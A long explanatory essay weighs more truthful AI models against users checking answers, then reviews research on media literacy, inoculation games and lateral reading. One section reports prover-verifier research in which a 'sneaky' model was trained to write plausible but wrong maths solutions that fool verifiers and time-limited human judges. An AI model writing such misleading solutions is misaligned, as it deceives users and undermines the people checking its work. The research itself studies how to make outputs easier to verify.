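Users who relied on checking alone would have to check about 87% of the answers, more than twice as many as before, to match the effect of halving the model's error rate. To match a tenfold cut, they would have to check every answer and catch 93% of the errors. At their current rate of 75%, a quarter of the 100 errors would still get past them.

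When a model makes fewer errors, each check catches fewer of them on average. If 10% of answers are false, 100 checks catch an average of 7.5 errors, but if 1% are false, they catch fewer than one. Better models and more checking therefore partly replace each other. In a numerical example in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), under some market conditions, it pays to use a model that hallucinates 20% of the time and check its output more, rather than pay six times the fee for one that hallucinates 13% of the time. Using both remedies still leaves fewer errors than using either alone. In the invented example, halving the error rate alone would leave 50 false answers and checking alone leaves 70, but both together leave 35.

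Honest signals of doubt, by contrast, make each check more valuable. Suppose the model makes as many errors as before but flags 200 answers as uncertain, and these contain 80 of the 100 errors. Users who check only the flagged answers catch 60 errors and accept the other 40. They do half as much checking as at the start and accept fewer false answers, because 100 checks now catch 30 errors instead of 7.5. The flags are only useful if somebody acts on them, so honesty about uncertainty and checking by users reinforce each other.

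A fact-checking experiment supports combining the two. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability for each statement. When people judged every statement with this probability shown to them, they were right 72.3% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. When the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people judged only the uncertain ones, accuracy rose to 74.9% and people spent less than half as much time. However, the participants were judging other people's statements, not a chatbot's answers, and the system chose which cases they saw. Ordinary chatbot users would have to decide for themselves to accept the AI's confident answers without checking them.

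### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats errors as independent, so that a check is equally likely to catch any of them, but the model and the user's source may share a mistake. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors come from false web pages that also appear when users search, and a check catches only 10% of these. Users who checked everything would then accept 51 false answers instead of 25.

People are also poor at allowing for such overlap. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists treated their own information and an AI's predictions as independent. Someone who does this counts the same evidence twice when the two agree. In an interview with MIT IDE, Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information people are not already using. Such a tool might be less accurate by itself but more useful to the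 person working with it.

Another assumption is that all errors matter equally. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers concern medicines, five of those are false, and each false one does 100 times as much harm as any other error. Users who check only the 50 medical answers prevent 63% of the total harm, whereas checking 400 answers at random prevents 30%. Someone who checked only flagged answers could miss a wrong dose that the model stated confidently.

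The formula also holds the amount of checking constant when the model improves, although people tend to check less when a machine is usually right. In the example, users accepted 70 false answers in 1,000 before the model improved. If they then stopped checking altogether, they would still be better off if the error rate fell below 7%. If it fell only to 8%, they would accept 80 false answers. Automation complacency could therefore cancel a small gain in truthfulness but not a large one.

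People may even have good reasons to stop checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the effort of checking against how much mistakes hurt them personally. In the main example, workers succeed at a task 75% of the time and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Some workers who are bad at spotting AI errors still hand over the task unchecked, because saving effort matters more to them than avoiding the extra failures. If the AI improved to 70%, more workers would do this, and the success rate of those who switched would fall from 75% to 70%. In the model, employers can reduce the problem by rewarding checking that they can observe.

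Finally, the formula leaves out correct answers that users wrongly reject. Suppose users reject 2% of the correct answers they check. At a 10% error rate, 400 checks lead them to reject 30 false answers and about seven correct ones. At a 1% error rate, they reject three false answers and about eight correct ones, so checking at random does more harm than good unless accepting a false answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one.

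Agarwal and Moehring's fact-checking experiment suggests that this could happen with current models. On the same kind of statements, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was right 86.4% of the time with web search. The researchers estimate that sending people its uncertain cases would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o, and that letting people make every decision would reduce accuracy to 83%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older one's. The model may also be better than its score, because the researchers traced 12 of the 20 apparent errors they examined to wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key.

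### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can help users check answers by having models state their uncertainty. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park ran a pilot study in which a chatbot answered trivia questions and offered a button for viewing its source. Participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. The study had only six participants, too few to show how large the effect would be in general. The researchers attached the phrase to both right and wrong answers, so they tested whether doubt prompts people to check. Whether it leads them to check the answers that need checking depends on how well calibrated the model is.

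A link to a source may reassure people without informing them. Sohn and colleagues cite research in which citations raised trust even when they were irrelevant. They also cite a finding that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations did not support its answers. A quotation tied to its exact place in the source is much quicker to check. If Google had required its AI Overviews to quote the sentence behind each claim, a simple program could have searched James Keene's Wikipedia article for the words about a life sentence. If Keene's account is right, it would have found nothing. A reader would still have to judge the source, because a model can quote an unreliable page accurately or leave out a following sentence that changes the meaning.

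### Training a model to show its work clearly

Some answers come from a chain of reasoning that no single quotation can support. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to reach correct final answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging ones from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

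The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, earned rewards for writing solutions that the verifier rated as correct. In the "helpful" role those solutions had to be correct, and in the "sneaky" role they had to be incorrect. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so the prover had to find new ways to mislead the verifier each time.

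In one of the problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The rest of the calculation followed correctly from that mistake.

Over several rounds, people who had 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, though this result comes from a pilot with design flaws. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at hiding errors, and a developer would have to keep that model away from users.

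The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it achieved only about half the accuracy gain that came from training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracy of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Most users would be worse off with the clearer model. If they checked 40 of every 100 of its answers and caught every error, the 60 unchecked answers would still contain about 24 errors, compared with 20 in all 100 of the other model's answers.

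Kim and Lee therefore use two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to be easier to check while keeping the answer. In their tests, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. This avoided the loss of accuracy with small models, but they did not test whether people found the solutions clearer.

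More capable models do not necessarily reason more clearly. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the opening parts of reasoning written by 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. The most accurate model's reasoning ranked second to last on this measure. But another highly accurate model ranked first, and accuracy and clarity were only weakly related overall, so developers may be able to build models that are accurate and also reason clearly.

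Breaking an argument into small checks can also help, within limits that *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out mathematically. If a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, it has at most about a 3% chance of passing five in a row (0.5⁵). But if people carry out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim may pass all five only 77% of the time. More checks therefore let through fewer false claims but reject more true ones.

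This guarantee requires a known chance of exposing an error, however the model responds. A conference organiser who picks one of a timetable's 20 requirements at random and checks it against fixed records has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding a conflict if there is one. Few everyday questions to a chatbot allow such a test. Using a second language model as the checker does not remove the difficulty. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that it may miss flaws or reject sound arguments when the subject is near the limit of its competence. Some claims, such as that Suriname has the most forest per inhabitant, have no reasoning to inspect, so a user needs a good source for them, however clearly the model writes.

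### Proposals against overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues propose changes to models, to the products built on them and to what users learn. Developers often train models on people's ratings, and raters tend to prefer confident answers, right or wrong. The researchers suggest changing the rewards to discourage unwarranted certainty, and training models to express doubt in words or as scores. They would also reconsider human-like features such as expressions of empathy, which can make a system seem more competent than it is.

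The product could tell users briefly what the model is bad at and explain other possible answers when the model's confidence is low. It could also require an extra click to slow users down before an important decision. Requiring the click on every answer would waste time on the correct ones, so by the arithmetic above, the click would work best on answers that the model flags or that could do serious harm.

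Ibrahim and colleagues recommend teaching users lessons that correct specific misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanation of its answer must be reliable. They also want developers to describe a model's performance in terms the public can understand, since few people know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for their own questions.

They concede that the evidence of harm from overreliance on language models consists largely of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to poor measurement. They recommend controlled studies in which researchers plant errors in answers and record how often people check those answers and how often they accept them. Such studies would estimate v and d directly.

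### Where the three views part

Someone who relies on users, someone who wants to fix models first and someone who wants to combine the two could all accept the formula. They disagree about the real values of e, v and d, and about how far training or law can change them. Seven factual questions matter most:

- Does literacy training improve people's discernment and change what they do outside the classroom?
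- How long do the benefits last, and can courses reach people who are not in school?
- Do skills learned on news and websites carry over to AI answers?
- How often do people check AI answers when they are free not to? If they rarely do, better checking skills will prevent few errors, and the case for fixing models first becomes much stronger.
- When people do check, do they end up with the right answer?
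- Does making users legally responsible for AI errors lead them to check more carefully, or does it mainly decide who pays afterwards?
- How low can developers bring the error rate without making models decline too many questions, and can models reliably flag the errors that remain? Very low error rates would leave users little to catch. If errors remain common but the flags are good, combining the two has the most to offer, and if the flags are poor as well, users will have to find the errors without the model's help.

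## Does literacy training improve judgement and change behaviour?

Researchers have tested media literacy training in dozens of controlled experiments, using news headlines, social media posts and websites, not AI answers. People usually judge news somewhat better after training, at least when a researcher asks them to. There is much less evidence that training changes their behaviour when nobody prompts them to judge what they read.

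### Averages across many experiments

In a typical experiment, some participants read tips, watch a video or play a game about misinformation, while others do something unrelated. Everyone then rates true and false news items. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. The average effect was 0.60 standard deviations. Belief in misinformation fell by 0.27, discernment improved by 0.76, and sharing of misinformation fell by 1.04. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained participant was more discerning than about 78% of untrained participants and less inclined to believe misinformation than about 61% of them.

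Discernment improved much more than belief in misinformation fell, possibly because training also helped people accept true items, which counts towards discernment. But experiments differ in the outcomes they measure, so the two averages may describe different groups of people, and the gap between them may mean little.

The figure of 1.04 for sharing probably reflects mostly what people said they would do, and may be too high even for that. Experimenters seldom observe what people share. They usually show participants a post and ask how likely they would be to pass it on. *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 experiments, and the 16 that dealt with liking, sharing or commenting on posts all measured intentions. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 inoculation studies with 85,373 participants, found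 a much smaller effect than 1.04, even though it also used self-reports. People's stated likelihood of sharing misinformation fell by 0.23.

Huang and colleagues found larger effects when training took several sessions instead of one, and among college students compared with adults recruited through online job platforms. These comparisons are between separate experiments, so if researchers mostly give longer courses to students, the larger effects could come from the extra sessions or from the students' motivation. Trials of long courses, such as one in schools in the Indian state of Bihar, are a better test.

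A smaller meta-analysis, *Can Media Literacy Intervention Improve Fake News Credibility Assessment?* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), combined 33 studies with 36,256 participants and found a similar average improvement of 0.53, with games doing best. The two meta-analyses probably drew on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both also averaged over very different lessons, so a school can't use an average such as 0.60 to predict what its own course will achieve. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* criticises researchers for treating such lessons as standardised when the skills they teach vary considerably, and Anstead and colleagues found that studies did not share a definition of misinformation or of media literacy.

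### Detecting falsehoods and changing minds

Droog and colleagues counted how often training had a statistically significant effect on each outcome in experiments that compared training with no training or tested the same people before and after training.

| Outcome | Improved | No significant change | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging misinformation to be false | 40 | 11 | 0 |
| Judging correct information to be true | 2 | 7 | 10 |
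| Discernment between the two | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Intention to like, share or comment on misinformation | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Beliefs about the topic | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Attitudes to the topic | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Other intentions, such as getting vaccinated | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Behaviour | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Such a count gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one, and an experiment with too few participants can miss a real effect. Even so, training usually helped people recognise misinformation, but in most cases it did not measurably change what they thought about vaccines or climate change.

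One explanation is that more than four-fifths of the experiments tested training designed only to improve detection. Another is the continued influence effect, in which a claim still influences people after they learn it is false. Someone who finds out that a story about a politician taking bribes was invented may still trust that politician less. Attitudes also have many causes. A parent who recognises that a post about a vaccine is false may have other reasons for refusing the vaccine.

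Training often makes people feel more capable. It raised media literacy scores in six of nine results that Droog and colleagues counted, but researchers mostly measured media literacy by asking people to rate themselves, which is a poor substitute for testing them. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* notes that checking information as fact-checkers do may be especially hard for Swedish students who think they are already good at evaluating sources.

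In the most worrying row of the table, ten results showed people becoming worse at recognising correct information after training, and only two showed them getting better. Some of the apparent skill at spotting falsehoods may therefore be general suspicion.

### Separating discernment from suspicion

Psychologists distinguish the two with signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. Operators had to decide whether each blip was an aircraft or static. An operator who reported every blip would miss no aircraft but raise many false alarms.

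Applied to news, the theory assumes that every headline seems true to a reader to some degree. True headlines seem truer on average, but some false ones seem truer than some true ones. The reader has a personal cut-off for how true a headline must seem, and believes every headline that passes it. Discernment depends on how much truer the true headlines seem than the false ones, and response bias depends on where the cut-off is. A reader who raises the cut-off believes fewer headlines of both kinds.

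Researchers can estimate both quantities from two numbers: T, the share of true items that people accept, and F, the share of false items that they accept. The measure of discernment is called sensitivity, or d′ (not to be confused with the effect size d), and the measure of response bias is called c:

d′ = z(T) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(T) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 40% becomes −0.253. If a group accepts 70% of true items and 40% of false ones, its sensitivity is 0.524 − (−0.253), or about 0.78. A positive c means the group leans towards doubt, and a negative c means it leans towards belief.

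The table compares this invented group with two ways it might answer after a lesson.

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Afterwards, if only more suspicious | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Afterwards, if more discerning | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

In both cases, the group believes fewer false items than before, so a researcher who tested people only on false items could not tell the two lessons apart. Many studies have a similar limitation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 inoculation studies, but only 12 of them reported how well people told true information from false.

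Suspicion also does more harm outside the laboratory, where probably only a small share of what people read is false. Suppose someone sees 1,000 posts, of which 50 are false. If a lesson moved them from the first row of the table to the second, they would believe five fewer false posts and reject 95 more true ones.

Many researchers subtract F from T instead of calculating d′, but this difference can grow even when discernment doesn't improve. A group that accepts 95% of true items and 80% of false ones has a gap of 15 percentage points and a d′ of about 0.8. If its members became much more suspicious without becoming more discerning, they might accept 66% of true items and 34% of false ones. Their d′ would still be about 0.8, but the gap would more than double to 32 points, and a researcher using subtraction would report a large improvement in discernment. This effect could account for part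 of the 0.76 that Huang and colleagues found for discernment.

### The dispute over inoculation

Researchers disagree about inoculation because of signal detection theory, particularly in the case of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach the techniques of misinformation. In *Bad News*, players take the role of a misinformation producer. Early studies found that players rated false news as less reliable after playing.

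*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) re-analysed data from five of those studies. It used a version of signal detection analysis that compares answers at many possible cut-offs, and so makes weaker assumptions than d′. Where the true and false items were comparable, the games had not improved discernment. Players had become more likely to call any news item false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think this could be harmful, because a person who rejects good evidence about COVID-19 vaccines may do more damage than one who believes that 5G towers cause the disease.

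Hoes and colleagues gathered new data and came to a similar conclusion in a 2024 study. They found that people were more sceptical after inoculation but no better at telling true information from false, according to Stafford's essay on the dispute, *Helping people spot misinformation*.

Advocates of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. The team included Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who helped to develop modern inoculation theory. The team found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall.

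Stafford moved towards thinking that inoculation works after reading this, but he still worries that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group and may share a flaw that no amount of data would remove. For example, if the false items had unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without becoming better at judging ordinary news. The signs can also mislead. A player might reject a real *Foreign Policy* magazine headline, "Far-right extremism is a global problem", because it sounds like the polarising posts in the games.

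*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled the answers of 30,530 participants in 30 experiments, and its results support the critics. Neither media literacy training nor inoculation improved discernment, and both made people more willing to call information false. By contrast, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found a small benefit. People who had been warned to think about accuracy became better, by 0.11 standard deviations, at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action. Their judgements of true statements hardly changed, so there was little sign of added suspicion.

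Sacha Altay and Jan Pfänder, who study how people judge news, may be able to resolve some of this disagreement. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) sets out their registered plan to collect the raw answers from many laboratories' experiments and calculate d′ and c the same way for each. According to their slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), they had assembled 13 experiments by June 2025, and the effectiveness of such training was "not (yet) clear". They do not seem to have published a finished analysis since.

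Inoculation probably helps people recognise the manipulation techniques it teaches, at least in tests built around those techniques. Whether it makes them better at judging news in general will remain uncertain until independent groups reproduce the result of Simchon and colleagues.

### How well people judge news without training

The harm from added suspicion depends partly on whether people are too trusting to begin with. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay combined 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated true news and news that fact-checkers had found to be false. People rated the true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. This is a difference between ratings of two kinds of news, so it can't be compared with the 0.76 for training, which is a difference between two groups of people.

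People also leaned towards doubt, misjudging true news by more than false news. On a scale from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely accurate), the average rating before weighting studies by size was 0.36 for false news and 0.60 for true news, so people were off by 0.36 and 0.40 respectively. In the full analysis, this lean was 0.32 standard deviations. People showed it for news that favoured the other political side, but showed no clear lean either way for news that favoured their own.

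Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to help people accept true news than to help them reject false news. They add that if people believe falsehoods they are able to spot, the cause may be a lack of motivation or attention, which is hard to fix with lessons. The pooled analysis of 30 experiments offers some support for this. Financial incentives improved discernment without making people more suspicious, presumably because they gave people a reason to use abilities they already had.

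This baseline probably overstates how well people spot falsehoods outside the studies. The researchers told participants to judge accuracy, which people scrolling through a feed may not think to do. False news also tends to be more surprising and sensational than true news, which helps readers recognise it. Hallucinations rarely have these features, so people may be much worse at spotting them.

### Trials of lateral reading

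Most headline experiments test what people can work out from the headline itself. Lateral reading should be less likely to make readers distrust everything, because it gives them evidence about a particular source.

Lessons in assessing sources have helped on average, but their effects vary widely. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of such lessons. Some taught lateral reading, while others taught students to compare several documents or to question a text's author and purpose as a historian would. The average effect was 0.42, and lateral reading had the largest effect. Lessons also worked better when students used the open internet rather than prepared texts. But the researchers calculated that 95% of comparable studies would have effects between −0.33 and 1.17, so a new course might help a great deal or do slight harm.

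In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested lateral reading in ordinary high schools. Teachers in an urban district gave six lessons of about an hour each over three months, as part of a compulsory government course. Edutopia, an education website, reports that 499 students took part and that half had the lessons. One test used minimumwage.com, a site run by a food industry front group. Students got full marks only if they found out who was behind the site and found sources that challenged its claims. Students who had the lessons improved significantly in judging online content.

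A Canadian programme had similar results on a larger scale. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, followed 2,278 middle and high school students through CTRL-F, a curriculum that taught them to investigate sources, check claims and trace information to its original context. The study compared 316 of these students with 287 in control classes matched by teacher. The curriculum made students more likely to prefer and use lateral reading.

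These are better tests than rating headlines, since students had to find information for themselves. But the students knew they were supposed to evaluate a site, and in the American study the same research group wrote both the lessons and the tasks. A student could learn how to get full marks for evaluating minimumwage.com and still not check other sites when reading at home.

Adults outside school gained less. In *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), researchers randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults to a lesson in lateral reading, a lesson in searching for evidence on a specific claim, or a control group. Both lessons slightly improved discernment, though some gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer clearly ahead of the control group.

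In the German lessons, lateral reading lowered people's trust in untrustworthy sources, while the lesson in searching raised their trust in trustworthy ones. If people lean towards doubting true news, as Pfänder and Altay found, the lesson in searching addresses the more common error. Searching is also closer to checking a chatbot's answer, because that check usually has to start from the claim. Researchers would still need to test separately whether people would use the skill on AI answers.

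### From rating headlines to acting unprompted

To check a claim fully, people must first suspect an error and decide to look into it. Participants in a headline experiment don't have to do either, because researchers tell them to judge accuracy. Someone who does well in the experiment may still believe the same headline in their social media feed at home, where no one has asked them to judge it.

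Researchers have rarely measured what people do in that situation. Only two of the 80 experiments that Droog and colleagues reviewed recorded actual behaviour. They could count the results of only one, in which training did not significantly change which video people wanted to watch next. The German trial is more encouraging because both lessons led people to search for more information, although they were taking part in a study at the time.

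Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tried to observe people who did not know they were in an experiment. They compiled a list of 967,640 Twitter users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation. Using Twitter's advertising system, they targeted some of these users with a 30-second inoculation video about emotional manipulation and others with an unrelated video about children's learning. In earlier studies, including one on YouTube, the inoculation video had made people better at recognising manipulation.

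Targeting Twitter users with an inoculation video made no meaningful difference to what they posted or shared. In the pilot study, about 0.47% of the tweets with links led to unreliable sites, both in the targeted group and in the control group. But this is weak evidence that inoculation fails to change behaviour, because Twitter's privacy rules meant that only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw a video, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. If everyone who saw the inoculation video had posted 10% fewer links to unreliable sites, the total for the whole group would have fallen by only 0.75%, which would be easy to miss among millions of tweets. Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that changing the number of hours they examined could produce significant effects in opposite directions, so a single positive result from a study like this would deserve caution too.

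How often people check matters as much as how well they do it. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 false posts, checks 5% of them, and recognises half of those she checks as false. She catches 25. A course that raised her success rate from 50% to 70% would be impressive in a classroom test, but she would then catch only 35. If the course instead got her to check twice as often, without improving her judgement, she would catch 50.

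## How long training lasts and whether it can reach everyone

Researchers usually test media literacy training soon after the lesson, but people will meet false answers for the rest of their lives. In the German trial of lateral reading, the benefit was no longer clear after two weeks. For training to substitute for truthful models, its benefits would have to last much longer than that, or it would have to be cheap enough to repeat. It would also have to reach people who left school long ago. The evidence on both duration and reach comes from news, health claims, social media posts and scam emails, not chatbot answers.

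### How quickly inoculation fades

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, measured how fast inoculation wears off. They ran five preregistered experiments (with plans recorded in advance) with 11,759 people in the United States. One tested a text, one tested the game *Bad News*, and three tested short videos.

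In one experiment, a text warned readers about a misleading petition, which suggests that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Participants later read about the petition and estimated what share of climate scientists think humans are responsible (the right answer is 97%). Among people who had no warning, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who read the warning just beforehand, the average rose from 85% to 92%. But the warning also told them about the scientific consensus, so the experiment partly tested whether they remembered a fact.

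After playing the game *Bad News*, participants rated how reliable misleading posts were. Other participants watched a video, 30 seconds long in the final experiment, that explained how posts use emotional language to manipulate people. They then rated a mix of manipulative and neutral posts, so the researchers could measure how well they told the two apart.

The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, relative to people who had no inoculation. Some participants also had a booster, a second lesson about nine days after the first.

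| | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.44 (best of three boosters) |

The text lost almost half its effect in about a week and more than 60% in a month. The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days, and a five-minute booster version did not restore it. However, dropouts reduced the groups to an average of 135 people instead of the planned 220, so the study could have missed a small lasting effect. Players also rated only misleading posts, so even the large initial effect could partly reflect a general suspicion of posts.

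The video's effect seems to have lasted longest, but everyone in that experiment had also answered test questions straight after watching. Maertens and colleagues think the questions acted as a booster, because the video's effect disappeared within two weeks in an earlier experiment that tested each person only once. Ordinary viewers, who take no test, would probably forget the video sooner than the table suggests.

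### Forgetting and motivation

In the traditional theory of inoculation, a warning makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to resist. If the effect fades because people stop feeling threatened, a second warning should restore it. If it fades because they forget what they learned, they need to hear the explanation again.

The last video experiment compared these remedies. Nine days after the first video, one group watched a booster video with emotional music that warned of manipulation but did not explain how it works. Another group watched a calm booster that repeated the explanation. At 29 days, the effect was 0.44 with the explanation booster and 0.26 with the warning booster, which was hardly more than the 0.23 with no booster.

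Other results point to forgetting. How much of the lesson people recalled on a quiz best predicted how well they resisted misinformation, whether they had read the text, played the game or watched the video. Repeating the lesson improved their recall without making them feel more motivated. The benefit also faded fastest in the first days, as memories do.

But the experiment did not rule out motivation, because the second warning did not make viewers more motivated and so could not test the effect of extra motivation. Memory doesn't fully explain the results either. A third group watched the original video again, which improved recall slightly more than the calm booster did (0.33 against 0.27), yet their effect at 29 days was only 0.25. All these participants judged posts at a researcher's request.

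### A four-month course in Bihar

Longer courses may leave more lasting skills. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested one in Bihar, India's poorest state, with about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. They randomly chose about half the villages for a course on health misinformation. Pupils in the other villages took lessons in conversational English, so that both groups spent similar time with new teachers and classmates.

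The misinformation course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Pupils learned what misinformation is, how their own biases affect what they believe, and how to judge a source or trace a photograph. In the last session, they acted out a family dinner where a parent repeats a false health claim and the child has to respond.

In the weeks after the course, pupils judged eight health claims, four true and four false. The teachers had discussed only two of them. The trained pupils' discernment was 0.32 standard deviations higher than that of the pupils who learned English. The paper's introduction gives the same figure for decisions about what to share, but its detailed results give 0.21. Trained pupils were also less inclined to rely on alternative medicine for serious illnesses.

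About four months later, the researchers telephoned a random group of 2,059 pupils. Those who had taken the course still scored 0.26 higher on discernment about health claims. India had held a general election in the meantime, and trained pupils also scored 0.31 higher on political stories that had spread during the campaign, even though the course had avoided politics. Their parents, who had taken no lessons, scored 0.27 higher on health claims, perhaps because the pupils brought handouts and homework home.

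Some of the improvement on health claims could have come from pupils becoming more suspicious in general. Almost all of them already believed the true claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, so more suspicion would have changed their answers mainly on the false ones and could have looked like better discernment. Amar and colleagues found slightly more doubt about true claims just after the course. They consider this an acceptable tradeoff in a place where people tend to believe nearly everything and well-known news outlets also spread falsehoods. Four months later, they could no longer detect the extra doubt. The result on politics is harder to explain by suspicion, because trained and untrained pupils believed the true political stories about equally often.

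The course had no overall effect on what pupils did to counter misinformation. The researchers offered them a lottery for either a newspaper subscription or an entertainment magazine, and invited them to volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who would correct rumours during a crisis. Trained pupils were no more likely to choose the newspaper or volunteer, but most pupils in both groups gave the keenest possible answers, which left little room for improvement. Boys improved on these measures and girls did not. The researchers attribute this to customs that discourage girls from taking public roles, though the difference could be due to chance. Trained pupils also reported checking facts more often, but nobody observed whether they did.

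### Why shorter courses in poorer countries failed

An earlier experiment in India had a very different result. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan gave people an hour of in-person training during the 2019 election and tested 1,224 participants. On average, the trained group was no better at identifying misinformation, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at recognising false stories that suited their politics.

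Some media literacy programmes in poorer countries have had an effect, although Amar and colleagues say every previous one failed. They also cite gains of 0.11 from written tips in India and 0.12 to 0.15 from a video in Côte d'Ivoire. The tips worked among urban Indians who used the internet, but had no effect when researchers delivered them face to face elsewhere in the country.

The Bihar course lasted longer than these programmes, but it also differed in other ways. Its pupils were teenagers who had volunteered for a government course and would earn a certificate. It dealt with health, where party loyalty may matter less than in an election. The researchers picked 50 teachers from 400 applicants and recruited the English teachers separately, so better teaching could explain part of the gain. Badrinathan, who worked on both experiments, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that official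 backing made parents want to send their children and led pupils to take the classes seriously. Her team's next study, in Brazilian public schools, will compare two ways of teaching the subject, which should help show what caused the gain.

### Cheap videos for millions of people

Social media advertisements can reach far more people than a course. Social Science Space's *Prebunking on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation* (2022) describes a campaign that showed inoculation videos to about a million American YouTube users. In a quiz taken within 24 hours, viewers were about 5 to 10% better than other users at recognising the manipulation technique explained in their video.

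van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, report a larger and longer-lasting effect on Instagram. In February 2025 they showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. It used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. Over the next ten days, the researchers showed users another invented headline and asked which of two techniques it used. Of the viewers who answered, 60% chose correctly, compared with 38% of users who had not seen the video. Five months later the gap was still 22 percentage points.

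The advertisements cost $8.25 per thousand showings, or about $7,300 in total, which is two cents for each person reached. But only 12% of those people watched at least half the video, and the researchers polled only this group. If the gain of 21 points applied to everyone in that group, the campaign taught about 9,700 people to recognise the technique, at about 76 cents each, not counting the cost of making the video.

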